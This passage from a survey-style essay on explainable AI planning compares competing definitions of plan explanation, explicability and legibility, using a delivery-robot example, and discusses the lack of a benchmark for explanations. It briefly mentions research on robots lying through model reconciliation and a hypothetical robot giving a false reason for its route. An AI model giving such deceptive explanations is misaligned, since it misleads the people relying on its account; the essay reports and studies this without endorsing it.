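| A robot's narration of its journeys | Human factors | Plan-based |
| Excuses for unsolvable tasks | None | Model-based, inference reconciliation |
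| Lies | None | Model-based, model reconciliation |
| Plans that match expectations | Human factors | Excluded |

Even the term "contrastive" changed its meaning. Hoffmann and Magazzeni treat it as one of four themes, while the 2020 survey treats it as a property that an explanation can have. The survey's summary table marks causal-link proofs, excuses, one kind of unsolvability certificate and all the work on model reconciliation as contrastive. The term no longer distinguishes much when it covers all of these, including a certificate that can fill gigabytes.

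Other researchers classify explanations differently. *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, also from 2020, sorts them by the question the listener asks. Attributive explanations answer "why?", contrastive ones answer "why not?" or "what if?", and actionable ones answer "how can I get a better result?" The paper treats the purpose of an explanation as more fundamental than the kind of person who receives it, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues start with the kind of person. Sarwar uses contrastive explanation when a plan exists and model reconciliation when none does, but the 2017 paper that introduced model reconciliation dealt with existing, optimal plans.

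In 2024, An and colleagues wrote that the field still had no comprehensive taxonomy. In explainable reinforcement learning, the field's closest neighbour, Saulières (2026) reports no consensus on how to classify explanations of agents that learn by trial and error. His review, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, draws on 12 earlier surveys, covers more than 250 papers, and proposes another taxonomy.

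### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan that people will understand. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, found that researchers described such plans with terms whose meanings overlapped and sometimes conflicted. They proposed three definitions:

- An explicable plan is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal.
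- A legible plan reduces the observer's uncertainty about which goal the robot is pursuing.
- A predictable plan reduces her uncertainty about how the robot will continue towards a known goal.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* turns these ideas into scores. If $D(\pi, \pi')$ measures the distance between two plans, the explicability of $\pi$ rises as its distance to the nearest plan the observer expects falls:

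$$E(\pi) \propto \max_{\pi' \text{ expected}} -D(\pi, \pi').$$

The nurse who believes that the fire door is unlocked expects three actions: pick up, take the corridor, put down. The distance $D$ between two plans is the number of actions that appear in only one of them. The real corridor plan is at distance 1 from the expected plan because it adds the unlocking. The hall plan is at distance 3 because it adds two moves and leaves out the corridor. The corridor plan is therefore more explicable, although it costs 9 and the hall plan costs 8. The book also describes planners that weigh this extra cost against the cost of an explanation. Here, telling the nurse about the lock is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.

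The predictability of the opening steps $\bar{\pi}$ is higher if the observer can think of fewer ways to complete them:

$$P(\bar{\pi}) \propto \frac{1}{|\text{completions of } \bar{\pi}|}.$$

Once the robot has picked up the parcel and entered the hall, it can only go on to the ward and put the parcel down. The plan is now predictable, because the nurse can predict the remaining steps exactly, but it is still inexplicable, because she did not expect the robot to go that way.

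To see how legibility differs, suppose the hall also leads to a pharmacy and the nurse doesn't know where the robot is taking the parcel. She learns little when the robot enters the hall, but when it unlocks the fire door she can tell it is going to the ward, because the corridor leads only there. The corridor plan is more legible, but its cost is again higher by 1.

These definitions did not end the confusion. In robotics, Anca Dragan and two co-workers had formalised legibility in 2013 to describe movements that help an observer recognise the robot's goal. Other researchers later called the same idea transparent planning. The 2018 taxonomy restricts legibility to goals, but the later book extends it to any uncertainty about the robot's model. The book also uses "plan legibility" for uncertainty about which plan the robot is following, which is very close to predictability.

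Predictability also has a second meaning. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, relate it to minimal-cost plans, assuming that observers find efficient actions easy to predict. Researchers have also measured explicability by asking people to label the purpose of each action. Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone may recognise an action's purpose without having expected the action.

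In principle, the three ideas can share one framework. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) treats all of them in terms of what an observer believes and how her beliefs change as she watches. This makes the differences explicit, but it does not determine which of the three a robot should aim for. In the delivery task, each gain in legibility or explicability means giving something else up, and somebody has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss.

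### A workshop that widened its subject

The field's main meeting has been a workshop at ICAPS, the leading conference on automated planning. The call for the first workshop, *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018), included questions about almost everything researchers had called an explanation: why a plan is correct or good, why it contains a particular step, why no solution exists, and "why is this taking so long?" All eight topics on its list were about explanation, including how to evaluate it. Some of the 13 papers on the programme went beyond the call, covering transparent and explicable plans and the moral permissibility of plans.

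The different senses of "explanation" appeared side by side from the beginning. The programme for the second workshop (ICAPS, 2019) lists the contrastive method of Krarup and colleagues, the plan-property method of Eifler and colleagues, and the logic-based method of Vasileiou and colleagues in a single one-hour session. These groups knew of one another's work, so isolation is not a good explanation for their different definitions.

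By February 2023, the Explainable AI Planning workshop had become Human-Aware and Explainable Planning (HAXP). The list of topics in its *Call for Papers* (Sreedharan, 2023) had grown to 17, of which only three mentioned explanation or explainability. Others included recognising people's plans, specifying rewards for learning agents, and trust in teams of people and machines. Evaluating explanations was no longer a separate topic. The main conference has moved in the same direction, with a special track for human-aware planning and scheduling (ICAPS, 2026).

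The wider scope makes sense because a robot that behaves as people expect has less to explain. This scope also lets researchers share a workshop without agreeing on what an explanation is. The June 2026 ICAPS programme includes papers on goal conflicts, counterfactual policies, lying in model reconciliation, and whether language models explain plans well.

In one of the keynotes, Mark Keane discussed another kind of explanation, the semi-factual or "even if" explanation, which names a change that would not have altered the outcome. For example, the delivery robot could say, "Even if unlocking cost only 4.5, I would have gone through the hall", since the corridor plan would still cost 8.5. Keane reports in his abstract that people can find such statements counter-intuitive and may need them explained further.

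### Why the definitions diverged

The most common reason given for the lack of a shared standard is that different people need different things from an explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* adds that someone debugging a system is willing to learn its terms, so ease of understanding matters less for her than for an ordinary observer. People also ask for fewer explanations from a system they have come to trust through long use.

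Differences in audience account for some of the divergence, such as the gap between unsolvability certificates and conversational answers. But if they were the main cause, the field could have settled on one standard for each audience. Contrastive plans, model corrections and goal conflicts are all meant for end users. In the test above, the definitions still gave different results when the nurse, her question and the robot's answer stayed the same.

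Researchers also borrowed their ideas of explanation from different places. Causal links came from the need to check and repair plans. Contrastive explanation drew on philosophy and psychology, actual causation on structural equations, and the logical version of model reconciliation on abduction and belief revision. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) uses argumentation theory to build arguments that answer "Why this action?" or "How will the plan reach this goal?" What counts as a complete answer differs from theory to theory.

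A shared theory hasn't produced a shared standard either. Planning researchers took three properties of explanations from Miller's survey: social, selective and contrastive. In a summary table, Chakraborti and colleagues, who developed model reconciliation, credit all 11 of the listed papers on that method with all three properties. They mark explainable planning as a service, one of the main contrastive methods, as contrastive but neither social nor selective. Supporters of the contrastive approach could reply that a user who chooses her own questions also selects what the system tells her.

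Assumptions about the user's beliefs are a deeper source of disagreement, because some of them can't all be true of the same user. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a service that generates explanations with the user's own planner and model. It says that people who trust both may still reasonably ask why the planner found a particular plan. The original theory of model reconciliation instead assumes that an explanation is needed only when the user's model is wrong. The locked door is therefore the whole explanation under the original theory, but it can't be news to the nurse under the service's assumption, because her model already includes it.

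Work on explicable and legible plans is just as divided. The 2018 taxonomy by Chakraborti and colleagues describes some methods that assume the observer has the same model as the robot, and others that try to learn the observer's model from people's feedback. It is often reasonable to assume that everyone expects a robot arm to take a short path. Expectations about whole tasks vary more, and Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd would suit a particular person. They also note that almost all this work assumed perfectly rational observers.

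These assumptions shape the evidence as well as the definitions. A method that relies on a known mental model needs experiments in which the researchers control what people believe, while one that relies on the user's questions needs experiments in which people are free to ask. An experiment designed for one method therefore doesn't test the other fairly.

Most definitions also come with their own test of success. A reconciliation succeeds if the plan is optimal in the corrected model, a contrastive method if the new plan contains the foil, and a certificate if a checker accepts it. An algorithm can pass its own test every time even if nobody understands the explanation. Researchers commonly want explanations to be short, but they measure length differently. "The fire door is locked" is one correction, a comparison of the two routes involves two plans with four actions each, and the conflict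 between delivering, keeping the door locked and avoiding the hall involves three goals. Each may be minimal under its own definition, but their lengths can't be compared without a common unit.

User studies could have provided an independent test, but they have not done so yet, partly because their results for preference, trust, understanding and performance often conflict.

### No competition for explanations

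Planning research does have a strong tradition of shared tests. The International Planning Competition (2023) aims to promote research, highlight challenges and provide new benchmark problems. Its 2023 edition had classical, learning, probabilistic, numeric and hierarchical tracks. For 2026, the International Planning Competition (2026) announced a numeric contest with separate tracks for optimal, satisficing (plans need not be optimal) and agile (speed is rewarded) planning. All three tracks use an agreed part of PDDL.

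None of these tracks is for explanations. No benchmark or competition for plan explanations appears to exist as of December 2026. The HAXP calls of 2023 and 2026 list benchmarking for human-AI interaction as a possible topic, but the 2026 programme includes no competition.

Plans are much easier to score than explanations. A program such as VAL can check and score a plan without knowing who will use it. To score an explanation of the hall plan, the organisers would also have to specify the question, what the nurse believes and what she needs the answer for.

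Researchers have built parts of such a test, often starting from the same well-known planning problems. For contrastive explanation, Krarup and co-workers generated 840 questions but no mental models. In the 2017 experiments on model reconciliation, researchers created mental models by deleting parts of the task but included no questions. Eifler and colleagues built tasks with many conflicting goals. Each group produced the inputs its own method needed, so their results can't be compared even when the planning problems are similar.

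The lack of a benchmark is probably both a cause and a consequence of the disagreement. Organisers cannot score explanations until they agree on some measure, and without shared test cases there is little pressure to agree. But a competition can start before a field matures. The 2026 planning competition introduced a track for epistemic planning, which deals with what agents know and believe. According to its website, *epistemic competition*, the track should narrow the gap between this area and more established kinds of planning, and provide benchmarks for future research. Explanation researchers could start a competition too, and report several scores instead of naming a single winner.

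### The same complaint in machine learning

Machine learning has a similar problem on a larger scale. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The papers are not about planning, and most explain or examine models such as neural networks. Almost half demonstrate applications in computer vision.

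| What the paper contains | Share of the 617 papers |
|---|---|
| A new method | 77% |
| A test of whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| A new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| A formal definition of what explainability should achieve | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

The percentages are approximate. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 questions about each paper, and the researchers checked only 25 of these answers by hand, agreeing with 88%. The 12% error rate is as large as either of the 11% figures, so the true shares could be noticeably different, but the preference for new methods is too strong to be an artefact of these errors.

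Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, one of the two most common difficulties. About three quarters still said the methods had been moderately or significantly helpful. As in the experiments with planners, people can find explanations useful without being able to tell whether they are good.

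The paper argues that the field developed methods too early, before it had clear aims and ways to test them. It rejects deep learning, where theory followed practice, as a precedent for agreement emerging later, because deep learning had a clear signal of progress in better predictions on shared benchmarks, and explainability has no such signal. Planning fits this argument well, since the competition showed which planners were better but there was no comparable test for explanations of their plans.

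Planning, by contrast, has many formal definitions, but they have not brought agreement. User studies may also be less rare in planning. In the summary table of the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, 13 of the 33 papers have one. They chose the papers themselves and included some on learning agents, so this share isn't directly comparable with the 11%. Formal definitions are not enough by themselves, because a definition helps others compare methods only if they accept it as a test of their own work.

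### Does the field need a single standard?

*“Explanation” Is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) argues that the word covers several different things and that one standard cannot fit them all. It calls for researchers to judge an explanation by its function, its audience and what information the system can access about its own reasoning.

One example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants the rule that led to the damage, to decide who is responsible. Each could receive a true explanation that is useless for their purpose.

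Plan explanations serve different purposes, which is a good reason not to rank them all on a single scale. A proof that no plan exists, for example, does a different job from a suggestion to fetch the key. But this argument supports one standard for each purpose, not one for each method. If the nurse wants to know when the robot will use the corridor, researchers can find out whether a causal link, a comparison of costs or a fact about the lock helps her most.

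Without such comparisons, pluralism becomes an excuse for researchers to choose their own test for each method. Leaving the judgement to users doesn't solve this. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people accepted empty statements that had the form of an explanation.

Gilpin and colleagues propose something like a nutrition label that would rate an explanation separately for interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (how much detail it gives) and faithfulness to the system. "The fire door is locked" would score well for interpretability, and for accuracy if the door is locked. It would score low for elaborateness because it leaves out the cost of unlocking the door, which the nurse needs to know to understand why the robot doesn't simply open it. She would still have to decide how much detail she needs.

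Most other methods could also be tested in the way suggested for a language model's stated reasons, by changing the task and asking for a new plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* calls an explanation sound if it is the real reason for the decision, so the decision should change when the stated conditions no longer hold. "The fire door is locked" passes this test because unlocking the door changes the plan. If the robot had said that it avoided the corridor because the floor was wet, the explanation would fail, since drying the floor would not change the plan.

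This test rules out irrelevant reasons but doesn't choose among relevant ones. "The hall leads to the ward" also passes, because without that connection the robot would have to take the corridor. The test also needs care when several reasons are each sufficient, because removing one may leave the decision unchanged, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's.

Shared test cases would help with the choice. Each case could include a task, a plan, a question, the listener's beliefs, and something she has to do afterwards. One nurse might think the fire door is unlocked, another that unlocking it costs 1, and a third might have every fact right but not have added up the costs. Each method would answer all three, using only the information it normally requires. The nurses would then predict the robot's route when the door has been left open, or decide whether to accept a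 plan with an error. Researchers could report these results along with each answer's length and computation time.

Researchers could use such a collection and keep their own definitions. They would have to test contrastive methods on listeners with false beliefs, and model reconciliation on listeners who have the facts and still don't understand. They would also still have to decide how much extra reading a busy nurse should do for a slightly better chance of predicting the robot correctly, since no benchmark can determine that.
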